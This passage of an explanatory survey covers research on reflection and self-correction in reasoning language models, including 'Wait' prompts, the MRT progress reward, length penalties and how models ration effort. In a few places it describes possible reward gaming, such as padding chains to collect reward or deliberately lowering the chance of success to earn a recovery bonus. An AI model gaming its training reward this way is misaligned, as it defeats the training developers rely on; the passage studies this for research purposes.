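In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI looked further back, at 40 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-2. They gave each checkpoint worked solutions containing planted mistakes, followed by "Wait,". With six sets of tasks, there were 240 combinations of checkpoint and task set. The model recovered from at least one planted mistake in 231 of them, and from at least one of its own mistakes in 154, or 64.2%. One recovery was enough for a combination to count, so 64.2% is not a success rate. The researchers also counted every right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned the mistake.

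More pretraining helped the models notice their own mistakes more than it helped them fix those mistakes. On GSM8K, the correlation with the logarithm of pretraining compute was 0.75 for how often a model openly acknowledged a mistake, but only 0.26 for how often it reached the right answer. The researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had failed.

A further experiment suggests how "Wait," helps. On planted mistakes in a revised version of GSM8K, accuracy closely followed

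$$a_{\text{wait}} = e\,a_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,a_{\text{silent}}.$$

Here $e$ is how often the model openly acknowledges the mistake after "Wait,", $a_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy after the stronger prompt "Wait, I made a mistake", and $a_{\text{silent}}$ is how often it recovers without comment when the prompt adds nothing. Suppose a model recovers 60% of the time when told and 10% of the time silently. If it acknowledges 40% of its mistakes, its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%. Acknowledging 80% would raise its accuracy to 50%, even if it got no better at repairing the mistakes it acknowledges. Training could therefore improve a model considerably just by making it use a skill it already has more often.

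Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found a similar unused capacity in the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. On its own, the base model reflected in 0.6% of its responses. When given a reasoning model's partial solutions, cut off just before a word such as "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. Some of this increase is probably imitation, since language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. The reasoning model itself reflected in nearly every response, so later training still has a lot to add.

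The best evidence that reinforcement can do more than this is *SimpleRL-Zoo*, in which Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and had GPT-4o label the behavior in the models' responses. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B checked their work from the start, and their behavior changed little. In Mistral-Small 24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. Kou and colleagues found that this same trained model almost never used "wait", so it apparently learned to check its work without using that word.

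Language models can mislabel revisions. Kou and colleagues had experts identify genuine revisions in 60 sentences from OLMo-3, and by the experts' labels the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over reinforcement training. One model judge's labels instead showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's labels agreed with the experts'. The first judge's main error was labeling too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. That error would hide a rise rather than create one, so it can't explain the result for Mistral.

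"Nearly 0%" could also mean that the habit was rare rather than absent. Training samples eight responses to each problem, so one pass through 8,000 problems produces 64,000 responses. A habit that appears in one response in a thousand would turn up 64 times, often enough for reinforcement to strengthen it if it is correlated with success. These data therefore can't show whether the habit emerged from scratch or was very rare and then amplified.

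### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

If reinforcement mostly amplifies existing habits, a model that lacks useful ones should gain little. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this on Countdown in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They gave two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, the same reinforcement training. Both started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

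The researchers looked for four habits in the responses: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. This is only a correlation, since the two models differ in many other ways.

To test for a cause, they briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen habits. If the examples included backtracking, reinforcement training then brought Llama to Qwen's level or beyond. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama reached just 30% to 35%, so extra text alone did not explain the improvement. Fine-tuning Qwen on examples with empty reasoning made it stop using the habits it already had.

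Examples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as those that ended in correct ones. This is plausible because a search can be sensible even when it fails. The result rules out the explanation that Llama had simply learned correct solutions from a stronger model.

When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement increased checking and backtracking and reduced the other two. When the examples paired backtracking with only one of those two, that habit persisted. Which habits grow seems to depend on which others the examples contain and on the task, since Countdown particularly favors trial and error.

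The preparation also works without Countdown examples. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that displayed the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. Reinforcement then raised Llama to about Qwen's level. The same amount of rewritten mathematics without the habits made little difference. For these two models, the habits present at the start largely determined whether reinforcement worked.

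### How often reflection changes the answer

None of this shows that a finished reasoning model benefits from its reflections. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit in eight reasoning models. They marked every point where a response reached a possible final answer and counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

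The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is. Most first answers are right, and checking a right answer can only confirm it or replace it with a wrong one. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and responses became 29.9% shorter. Continuing past the first answer therefore corrected a net 3.8 of the 19.1 problems per hundred that would otherwise have been wrong, or about a fifth. On AIME 2025, where the model most needed correction, stopping early lowered accuracy by 5.8 points.

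Reinforcement learning did not seem to improve this kind of correction. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 points. In the larger model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. In supervised training, raising the share of examples that contained a successful correction from none to all had no clear effect on how often models corrected themselves, which fits Kumar and colleagues' experience.

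However, a "first answer" may come after thousands of tokens of work. If a model catches an algebra mistake and then reaches the right result, Kang and colleagues count this as a correct first answer, not as reflection. On harder problems the first answer comes later, which leaves more room for such checks. Their findings are strong evidence against reinforcement teaching models to correct finished answers, but provide little evidence about whether it teaches them to check intermediate steps.

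Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses to the same question, which controls for the possibility that models reflect more on hard problems. For nearly half the questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. This is still hard to interpret because a model may reflect when an attempt is going badly, so reflection could help even if the responses that contain it are no more accurate than the others.

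Intervening directly on a model's internal activity avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues identified a pattern of activity that distinguishes the moments just before a model writes "wait" from otherwise similar moments. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy by up to 12% on their benchmarks, and weakening it shortened responses by more than 32% with no significant loss of accuracy. Many reflections seem dispensable, although adding more can sometimes help. However, the pattern may also affect other things, such as how long the model keeps working. The reasoning model in their main comparison had also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1 rather than through its own reinforcement training.

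### Does reinforcement improve checking?

A longer search pays only if the model can recognize a wrong answer, so it matters whether outcome reward improves that ability. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), published in February 2026, tested a 4-billion-weight Qwen model after reinforcement in different subjects. Each version judged its own solutions, seeing either the final answer alone or the full chain of thought. All versions had first gone through the same supervised fine-tuning. These are average scores over four benchmarks:

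| Reinforcement training | Judging from the answer alone | Judging from the full solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Instruction following | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Tool use | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Five subjects together | 73.9 | 58.1 |

The versions that were better at solving problems tended to be better at judging bare answers (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging full solutions (−0.53). Training on five subjects together raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 56.0% to 81.2%, but the model became much worse at judging its own reasoning.

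The effects behind these averages differed widely by subject. Mathematics training made the model slightly better at judging full solutions to AIME problems, raising its score from 91.8 to 93.8. The collapse after mixed training came mostly from science questions and from instruction following, where the score dropped from 72.3 to 27.5. The researchers suggest that in instruction following, a judge reads a stated plan such as "I will output exactly three bullet points" and fails to notice that the output doesn't follow it. The versions also judged different solutions, and a stronger solver's mistakes may be harder to spot. The correlations are based on only a handful of models.

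Even so, there is little evidence here that outcome reward reliably makes a model better at checking. Chen and colleagues' work on self-verification found a similar result for small models, though their largest model got better at checking when it learned to answer. Training with tools is the exception. The model acts over several turns and sees what each action returns, much as the lever player sees each payout. The researchers think this practice in reacting to results improved its checking.

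### Learning when to check

Reinforcement can produce an inner loop even if the habit of checking comes from pretraining. In the two-lever game, an untrained player who pulls at random already switches levers after half of its failures. All it learns from training is to make switching depend on failure. Similarly, a base model that occasionally writes "wait" could learn from the outer loop to do so more often and at better times, when something has gone wrong.

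If this reply is right, reinforcement should make reflection more sensitive to mistakes, not just more common. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 a series of correct steps, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement, it did so after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct passages. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%.

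Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates sensitivity from a general readiness to respond. If $H$ is the rate of responses to errors, $F$ the rate of false alarms, and $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model distinguishes errors from correct steps better, and a lower $c$ means that it writes "wait" more readily in either case. In OLMo-3, $d'$ rose from 0.77 to 1.29 and $c$ fell from 0.46 to 0.01. Reinforcement therefore made "wait" both more frequent and better timed, since greater frequency alone would not have changed $d'$.

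Reinforcement improved the timing only modestly. If one passage in ten contained an error, about 21% of the model's "waits" would follow an error before reinforcement, and about 24% afterwards. The model catches many more errors, but about three quarters of its "waits" would still follow correct passages. The errors were also planted, and Tsui's results suggest that models have more trouble catching their own mistakes. When reinforcement followed supervised fine-tuning, the more usual order, the frequency and timing of "wait" changed little.

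The selective growth of habits in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments and the disappearance of the planted "Wait" also fit the reply, because in both cases training kept what went with success and discarded the rest. But the reply also requires that well-timed checks produce better answers, and the evidence for that is thinner. Kang and colleagues found almost no improvement in correcting wrong answers once they were finished, and nobody in these studies measured how much the checks before the first answer contribute, or whether reinforcement increases that contribution. Outcome reward may partly explain why timing improves so little, since it gives a needless check in a successful response the same credit as the check that made it succeed.

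## Rewarding progress instead of only the final answer

Qu and colleagues introduced meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) in March 2025. It tries to separate useful checks from needless ones by rewarding each episode for how much it raises the chance of a correct answer. Setlur and colleagues had called for such a reward two months earlier, in their post on meta-RL, but left open how to measure an episode's contribution.

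### Where long chains stop helping

MRT grew out of the study of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in which accuracy failed to rise steadily with more episodes. Qu and colleagues took 40 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They sampled four responses of up to 8,192 tokens to each problem. They split each chain into episodes of at least three steps, dividing at phrases such as "Wait". After every fifth episode, or every third for AIME, they cut the chain off, added a message that time was up, and had the model answer eight times from what it had written so far.

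In chains of 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose as the chain was cut later. In chains of 41 to 45 episodes, it stopped rising and sometimes fell, and a majority vote over answers from an earlier cut did better than letting the chain continue. Qu and colleagues find this surprising because a long chain is long enough to include such a vote. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without long reasoning, also did better on these problems, but that comparison is less fair because the model got credit if any of up to 32 answers was correct.

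Some of the flatness is probably a selection effect. A model that finds a convincing answer early tends to stop, so chains of more than 40 episodes are mostly those that were going badly. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, whose median reasoning was four to six times longer on items it got wrong than on items it got right. This selection effect better explains why long chains have low accuracy than why accuracy falls as a chain continues.

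Newer models also reach correct answers and then abandon them. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced models to give an answer after every line of reasoning. Qwen3 scored 58.3% on AIME 2025 when it finished normally, but it would have scored 91.7% if someone with the answer key had stopped each chain at its first correct guess. The higher score is an upper limit and includes lucky guesses, because a chain of about 370 lines gives the model hundreds of guesses. Stopping rules that don't need the answer key have done much worse. On problems with images, stopping once the guess had stayed the same for five lines roughly halved the reasoning but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

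### Regret within one chain

In the lever game, cumulative regret is the reward a player loses by not knowing from the start which lever pays. To apply the idea to a chain of thought, Qu and colleagues need a reward at every point in the chain, including points where the model has not answered yet. They get one from an answering policy, written $\mu$, which reads the problem and the chain so far and makes its best guess. In their experiments $\mu$ is the same model after the message that time is up, though another model could do the job. The regret over $k$ episodes is

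$$\Delta_k^{\mu}(x;\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \Big(J_r(x;\pi_j^*) - J_r\big(x;\mu(\cdot\mid x, z_{0:j})\big)\Big)\right],$$

where $J_r$ is the chance of a correct answer, $z_{0:j}$ is the chain so far, and $\pi_j^*$ is the best policy that fine-tuning the same base model could produce for a budget of $j$ episodes.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing the answer before it starts reasoning. The first episode raises the chance to 50%, the second lowers it to 40%, and the third raises it to 90%. For simplicity, assume the best policy is always right.

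| | At the start | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Regret at this point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Progress made by the episode | – | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

The regret adds up to 2.0. A chain that jumped to 0.9 in its first episode and stayed there would end equally well but have a regret of only 1.1. A chain has low regret if it gets close to the answer early and stays there, which is useful when the length of time the model will have isn't known in advance. Qu and colleagues call a model with this property budget-agnostic.

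Nobody can train on this regret directly, because the best policy is unknown. If every chain had the same number of episodes, as the definition assumes, the model couldn't affect the best policy's term, so that term could be dropped. Minimizing regret would then be equivalent to maximizing the sum of the chances in the table's first row, which is RL²'s objective applied to forced guesses. But a real model chooses how many episodes to write. Without the best policy's term, each additional episode adds to the sum, so a model could get more reward by padding its chain.

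### The progress reward

Qu and colleagues instead reward the change from one point to the next. If $c$ is the chain before an episode $z_j$, the episode's progress is

$$r^{\mu}_{\text{prg}}(z_j; c) = J_r\big(\mu(\cdot\mid z_j, c)\big) - J_r\big(\mu(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

An episode can earn this reward without containing a better solution. For example, a check that shows 398 is wrong earns it if the model is then more likely to reach 408. MRT differs here from SCoRe, which scores each attempt by whether its own answer is correct.

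Progress has an awkward property, however. Added up along a single chain, the intermediate values cancel:

$$(0.5-0.2) + (0.4-0.5) + (0.9-0.4) = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7.$$

Total progress always equals the chance of a correct answer at the end minus the chance at the start. The chain that reached 0.9 in one episode therefore also scores 0.7, the same as the slower chain, even though its regret is little more than half as large. The chance at the end is also nearly the same as the outcome reward, so rewarding total progress mostly rewards the right answer a second time. In this form, the bonus would be closer to E-RL², which rewards only the last attempt, than to a measure of regret.

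The bonus can still matter in two ways. First, it can go to the episode that made the progress. GRPO would push all three episodes in the example equally, whereas per-episode progress adds +0.3 to the first, −0.1 to the second and +0.5 to the third. Training is then less likely to strengthen an episode that made no progress just because the chain succeeded.

MRT also takes the beginnings of its chains from an older copy of the model. The full objective is

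$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,z)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \mathbb{E}_{c_{j-1}\sim\pi_{\text{old}},\; z_j\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c_{j-1})}\; r^{\mu}_{\text{prg}}(z_j; c_{j-1})\right],$$

with $\alpha$ setting the weight of the bonus. The older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ writes the beginning $c_{j-1}$, and the current policy $\pi$ writes only the next episode. The terms no longer follow one another along a single chain, so they don't cancel. Each one asks how much the current model can improve on a given unfinished piece of work. Qu and colleagues chose this partly for convenience, since it fits existing training software, and partly because methods that improve on a fixed older policy have better theoretical guarantees.

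### Two ways to train it

The simpler procedure is filtered self-training, an extension of STaR, in which a model imitates its own successful answers. One round has five steps.

1. The model writes a chain for each problem, and the researchers divide the chain into episodes.
2. At the end of each episode, the model gives 20 forced answers. The share of correct ones estimates the chance of success at that point.
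3. The researchers keep the chain up to the point with the greatest accumulated progress. Because progress telescopes, this is simply the point where the chance of success is highest.
4. The model answers from there, and the example goes into the training set only if the answer is correct.
5. The model learns to imitate the collected examples, and the next round starts with the updated model.

The researchers would keep the whole example chain, since the chance of a correct answer is highest at the end. If a fourth episode had lowered that chance to 0.6, they would have cut that episode, and the model would have learned to answer after the third. Plain STaR would have kept all four episodes whenever the final answer was right.

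In the GRPO version, a frozen copy of the model writes the beginning of a chain and stops after a random number of episodes. The current model then produces a group of responses from that point. Half continue reasoning and half answer immediately, and GRPO compares their rewards. Suppose all four continuations end correctly, but only two of the four immediate answers are correct. Six of the eight rewards are then 1, and each continuation gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58. Without the immediate answers, the four continuations would have had identical rewards and therefore zero advantage, so the model would have learned nothing from them. If all the immediate answers had also been correct, the continuations would again have had zero advantage, which seems appropriate because the extra reasoning didn't improve the result. After a number of updates, the researchers freeze a new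 copy and repeat the process.

In this version, Qu and colleagues give the bonus once, at the end of the response, instead of after each episode. If $r$ is the outcome and $p$ is the chance of success where the frozen copy stopped, a continuation earns roughly $r + \alpha(r - p)$. But $p$ is the same for every continuation from that point, so it averages out, as the first attempt's reward does in SCoRe, and leaves the outcome reward multiplied by $1 + \alpha$. The benefit of the GRPO version may therefore come less from the bonus than from the starting points used in training. The model continues unfinished chains of varying quality, and each update credits only the continuation.

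### Small gains in accuracy, larger savings in tokens

Qu and colleagues tested the GRPO version on two models with 1.5 billion weights. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already gone through outcome-reward training, on 919 old AIME problems. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, on 4,000 problems from a wider collection. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, with 20 samples per problem.

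| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with length penalty | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 50.8% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | – | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues report that MRT's gain is two to three times that of outcome-reward training. The ratio is correct, but the gains are small. MRT improved one model by 1.4 points and the other by 2.2, while GRPO improved them by 0.5 and 1.1, so MRT's lead is about one point for each model. Its largest lead on any single benchmark, 2.7 points on AIME 2024, is less than one problem out of 30. Qu and colleagues point out that models already trained with reinforcement learning have little room for improvement. That is reasonable, but it also means we can't tell from this experiment whether the ratio would hold where the gains are larger.

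The token savings look more impressive but need careful interpretation. With majority votes over up to ten responses, MRT matched the untrained distilled model's accuracy using a fifth of the tokens on AIME 2024 and about a quarter on the easier MATH500. MRT was only 1.2 to 1.6 times as token-efficient as GRPO, so most of the fivefold saving comes from reinforcement training in general. During training, MRT's responses were only slightly shorter than GRPO's, averaging around 5,000 tokens. When majority voting improves slowly with more samples, even a small gain in the model's accuracy replaces many samples.

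MRT also had lower regret than GRPO, measured against a policy that is always right. This held at budgets up to the 16,384 tokens used in training and up to twice that, where Qu and colleagues inserted words such as "Wait" to make the models continue. But they note that, for the GRPO version of MRT, all the models extrapolated similarly and MRT merely started from a higher accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence on the third working test, whether a learned procedure carries over to longer budgets. The researchers also found that DeepScaleR's regret was lower after its training stage with an 8,000-token limit than after the later stage with 16,000. A short budget at the start seems to encourage steady progress without any explicit bonus, which fits the advice in *e3* to raise the budget gradually.

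In further experiments, Llama models had to solve a problem, find the faulty step, return to it and try again. The base models could hardly produce a meaningful backtrack, and a progress reward, like an outcome reward, can only strengthen behavior that appears in the samples. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the models on constructed examples. MRT then needed 1.6 times fewer tokens than GRPO with a 3-billion-parameter model.

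A year later, Ai, Shan and colleagues (*SHAPE*, 2026) trained three models with GRPO, with their own implementation of MRT, and with a new method. Each cell gives average accuracy and average tokens per response on the same five benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
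| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

MRT was more accurate than GRPO for only one of the three models, but it used 14% to 24% fewer tokens for all three. MRT's dependable effect seems to be shorter responses at about the same accuracy. The researchers who ran this comparison had an incentive to favor SHAPE, their own method, which casts more doubt on SHAPE's lead than on the difference between MRT and GRPO.

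### Detours, cuts and cost

An episode can lower the chance of an immediate correct answer and still be worth writing. In the example, the second episode might have abandoned a half-right method and set up a better one, which made the final jump to 0.9 possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the episode with that later gain, giving it −0.1 + 0.5 = +0.4. The per-episode objective counts only the change within the episode, so it gives −0.1. The outcome reward still favors the chain as a whole, so the model may keep making such detours, but a large $\alpha$ would discourage the kind of exploration that meta-RL should teach. MRT's GRPO version mostly avoids this problem because its bonus covers the change from the cut to the end of the response. A successful response therefore earns a positive bonus whether the cut falls before or after the detour.

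Ai and colleagues have the opposite worry. They argue that MRT rewards recovery without penalizing the decline before it, so a model might learn to lower its chance of success and then earn a bonus for raising it again. In their runs, the share of steps that lowered the chance of success rose in spikes late in MRT training, while under SHAPE it fell steadily. But an episode's bonus under MRT depends on the chance of success before that episode, so the episode that causes the decline gains nothing from it, and the spikes may be ordinary training instability.

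The method also depends on where the researcher cuts the chain. Cutting at words such as "Wait" suits models descended from DeepSeek-R1, but Mistral-Small 24B learned through reinforcement to check its work while almost never using that word, so the method would treat its reasoning as one long episode. Ai and colleagues cut where the model is most uncertain about its next token. Going back to a fixed rule lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by only 0.3 points, so the exact rule seems to matter little for these models. The number of segments matters more, since accuracy rose as it increased from one to eight and then leveled off.

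The answering policy, $\mu$, is another weak point. The measured chance of a correct answer depends on how well the model answers when interrupted, and a useful but unfinished calculation may not help it guess. Qu and colleagues say it is unclear whether their choice of $\mu$ is the best.

Forced answers also require computation. With 20 answers at each of ten cuts, a single chain needs 200 additional answers. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that MRT uses more training computation than GRPO. They expect MRT to perform better even when both use the same total computation, but they did not run that comparison. Ai and colleagues kept the additional computation to 17% by limiting forced answers to 16 tokens and reusing the computation for the text before each cut. This only works if the answer is short, as it usually is in competition mathematics. Neither team tested a task such as writing proofs,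 where nobody can score a 16-token guess.

### Penalizing length directly

A developer could shorten reasoning by subtracting from the reward for every token. When Qu and colleagues tried such a penalty on DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, average accuracy fell from 54.5% to 50.8%, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 36.7% to 30.3%. The penalty saved more tokens than MRT did, but it also removed reasoning the model needed.

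Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) explain in *Learning When to Think* that GRPO can give even a small penalty a large effect. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct, and a mild penalty gives four of them a reward of 1.00 and the four longer ones 0.99. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.005, and the standard deviation is also 0.005, so dividing one by the other gives advantages of +1 and −1. These are as large as the advantages in a group where half the answers are wrong. Without the penalty, the problem would have contributed nothing, but now it pushes the model toward brevity as strongly as other problems push it toward correctness. Kassenaar and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the division.

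SHAPE combines a length penalty with progress. A classic theorem from 1999, on which Ai and colleagues build, says that rewards based on the difference between successive values don't change which policy is best, for the same reason that progress telescopes. They can only make it easier to find. To favor shorter chains, Ai and colleagues break this rule on purpose and reward an episode with

$$\gamma\,\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}},$$

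where $\Phi$ is the chance of success and $\gamma$ falls from 1 toward 0.9 as the episode gets longer. For a long episode with $\gamma = 0.9$, going from 0.4 to 0.9 earns 0.41 instead of 0.5. A long episode that changes nothing costs 0.02 if the chance is 0.2, but 0.09 if it is already 0.9. The model can afford to wander while it is stuck and pays more for going on once it has nearly solved the problem. When Ai and colleagues let $\gamma$ fall as low as 0.7, accuracy collapsed, and they think the model had started cutting its reasoning short to avoid the charge.

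*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures progress without sampling any answers, using how much each step raises the probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer. It then divides a length penalty among the steps according to how much each contributed. The earlier objection about unfinished calculations also applies here, since a necessary step may not immediately make the answer more probable.

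### Choosing how much to think

A length penalty that is the same for all problems discourages long answers to hard problems as much as to easy ones. Kassenaar and colleagues instead let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B choose a mode for each problem by starting its response with "NoThink", "Short" or "Long". The reward for a correct answer starts at 1.3 under NoThink and 1.2 under Short and falls with every token, while under Long it is always 1.0. NoThink therefore gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. During training, an answer that exceeds the limit for its mode counts as wrong.

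Left alone, such a model soon settles on a single mode, because a mode with a slight advantage appears more often and so gets reinforced more. The researchers made the model try all three modes early on and added a small correction in favor of neglected ones. By the end, the model used NoThink for about 20% of problems, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. On MATH-500, it used Long more often at each higher difficulty level, although it was never given the difficulty labels. Average length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model used 76% fewer tokens on GSM8K's easy word problems and 12% fewer on AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning.

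An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and longer reasoning did not solve the problems that the model failed. The longer mode therefore earned no extra reward, and the model collapsed onto one choice in every configuration.

*When2Think* (2026) reports similar behavior in another trained model, which reasoned at length on about 20% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and more than 70% of the hardest. Three competing models matched effort to difficulty less well. ThinkLess reasoned for almost the same length at every difficulty level, DeepScaleR wrote too much on easy problems, and AdaptThink wrote too little on hard ones.

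These models mostly decide how much effort to spend before they start, based on how the problem looks. An inner loop should also adjust its effort to how the work is going. SHAPE shows some sign of this, since its responses lengthened more steeply with difficulty than GRPO's and far fewer of them reached the token limit. Reasoning models in general seem to do this badly. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) separates recognizing that a problem is hard from deciding whether further work is worthwhile. Problems that take people longer also tend to produce longer chains in models, so the two largely match in recognizing difficulty, but people tend to give up on failing attempts and models tend to continue. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found both too much and too little reasoning in agents that use tools. The excess reasoning used more time, tokens and tool calls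 without a proportional improvement in results.

### Sharing effort among several problems

The clearest evidence that models ration effort poorly comes from Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*. They gave seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each question showed its point value, and a single token budget covered the whole exam. A good candidate would first look for points that take few tokens to earn, and would skip questions it had no real chance of solving.

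The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In exams of 20 questions, the correlation between a question's position and the tokens used on it was −0.48, so later questions got far fewer tokens. The correlation between point value and tokens used was only 0.11. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on 23% of the questions and wrote nothing about 69%. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average than with the same questions in the opposite order.

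Fan and colleagues also gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. In one set of ten-question exams, the models spent 32% of their reasoning on questions they could not solve even when given them separately. On exams of 20 questions, all seven models scored lower, by 5 points on average, than if they had answered each question separately with an equal share of the budget. Part of that difference may come from having many questions in one prompt. On exams of five questions, the shared budget gave slightly better results than equal shares.

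Telling the models to plan their budget helped them reach more questions. For the five smaller open models, the share of questions with substantial work rose from 40% to 54% in the longest exams. But they spread their effort more evenly across questions, and the correlation between effort and point value fell.

This failure is unsurprising if reinforcement produces only the inner loop that its tasks reward. In ordinary training each problem has its own token limit, so a model gains nothing by abandoning one problem to save tokens for another. In *ROI-Reasoning* (2026), the model first learns to predict whether a solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more, and to skip problems that aren't worth the tokens. Reinforcement learning then trains it on series of problems that share one token limit, though the model still has to take them in the order given.

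## New procedures or a sharper use of old ones

A model can have an inner loop that reinforcement training did not create. Suppose a base model answers a problem in many different ways, and a few of its answers include a check and a second attempt. If training only makes those answers more frequent, the outer loop has selected a behavior the model already had, which researchers usually call sharpening. If the trained model writes long combinations of attempts, checks and repairs that the base model almost never writes, training has taught the model a new procedure, which researchers usually call discovery.

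The "almost" is unavoidable. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives some probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every finite text. No correct solution is strictly absent from a base model, so the dispute can only be about how rare the solution was before training.

### What large numbers of samples can decide

If reinforcement only sharpens the use of existing procedures, the base model should solve everything the trained model solves, given enough samples. Researchers therefore compare the two models' pass@k with k in the hundreds or thousands, where the trained model's greater reliability gives it little advantage.

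Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.001$ per sample, and the trained model solves it with probability $p = 0.3$. The chance of at least one success in $k$ samples is $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Samples | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 97% |
| 256 | 23% | nearly 100% |
| 1,024 | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 4,096 | 98% | nearly 100% |

The trained model is 300 times as likely as the original to solve the problem on a single attempt. A study of these two models that stops at 256 samples will probably report that training made the problem solvable, but one that continues to 4,096 will almost certainly report that it was solvable before training.

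The answer also depends on whether one counts single decisions or complete solutions. Suppose a solution takes five decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly a quarter of the time. It then gets all five right with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. If training raises the chance of each correct decision to 79%, the model completes the solution 31% of the time. With ten decisions, the same training would raise the success rate from one in a million to 9%. Making already common decisions more reliable can therefore amount to discovering a solution that the base model almost never produced.

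The other difficulty is that a model can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing is right once in a thousand tries on average, as often as the base model in the example. Results at large k mean little unless someone checks the reasoning or the task is hard to pass by guessing.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known comparison of base and trained models comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mainly compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions that Zeng and colleagues had trained by rewarding correctness alone, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew.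 On the Minerva benchmark, the base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 samples. The pattern was the same for programming problems and problems with images.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

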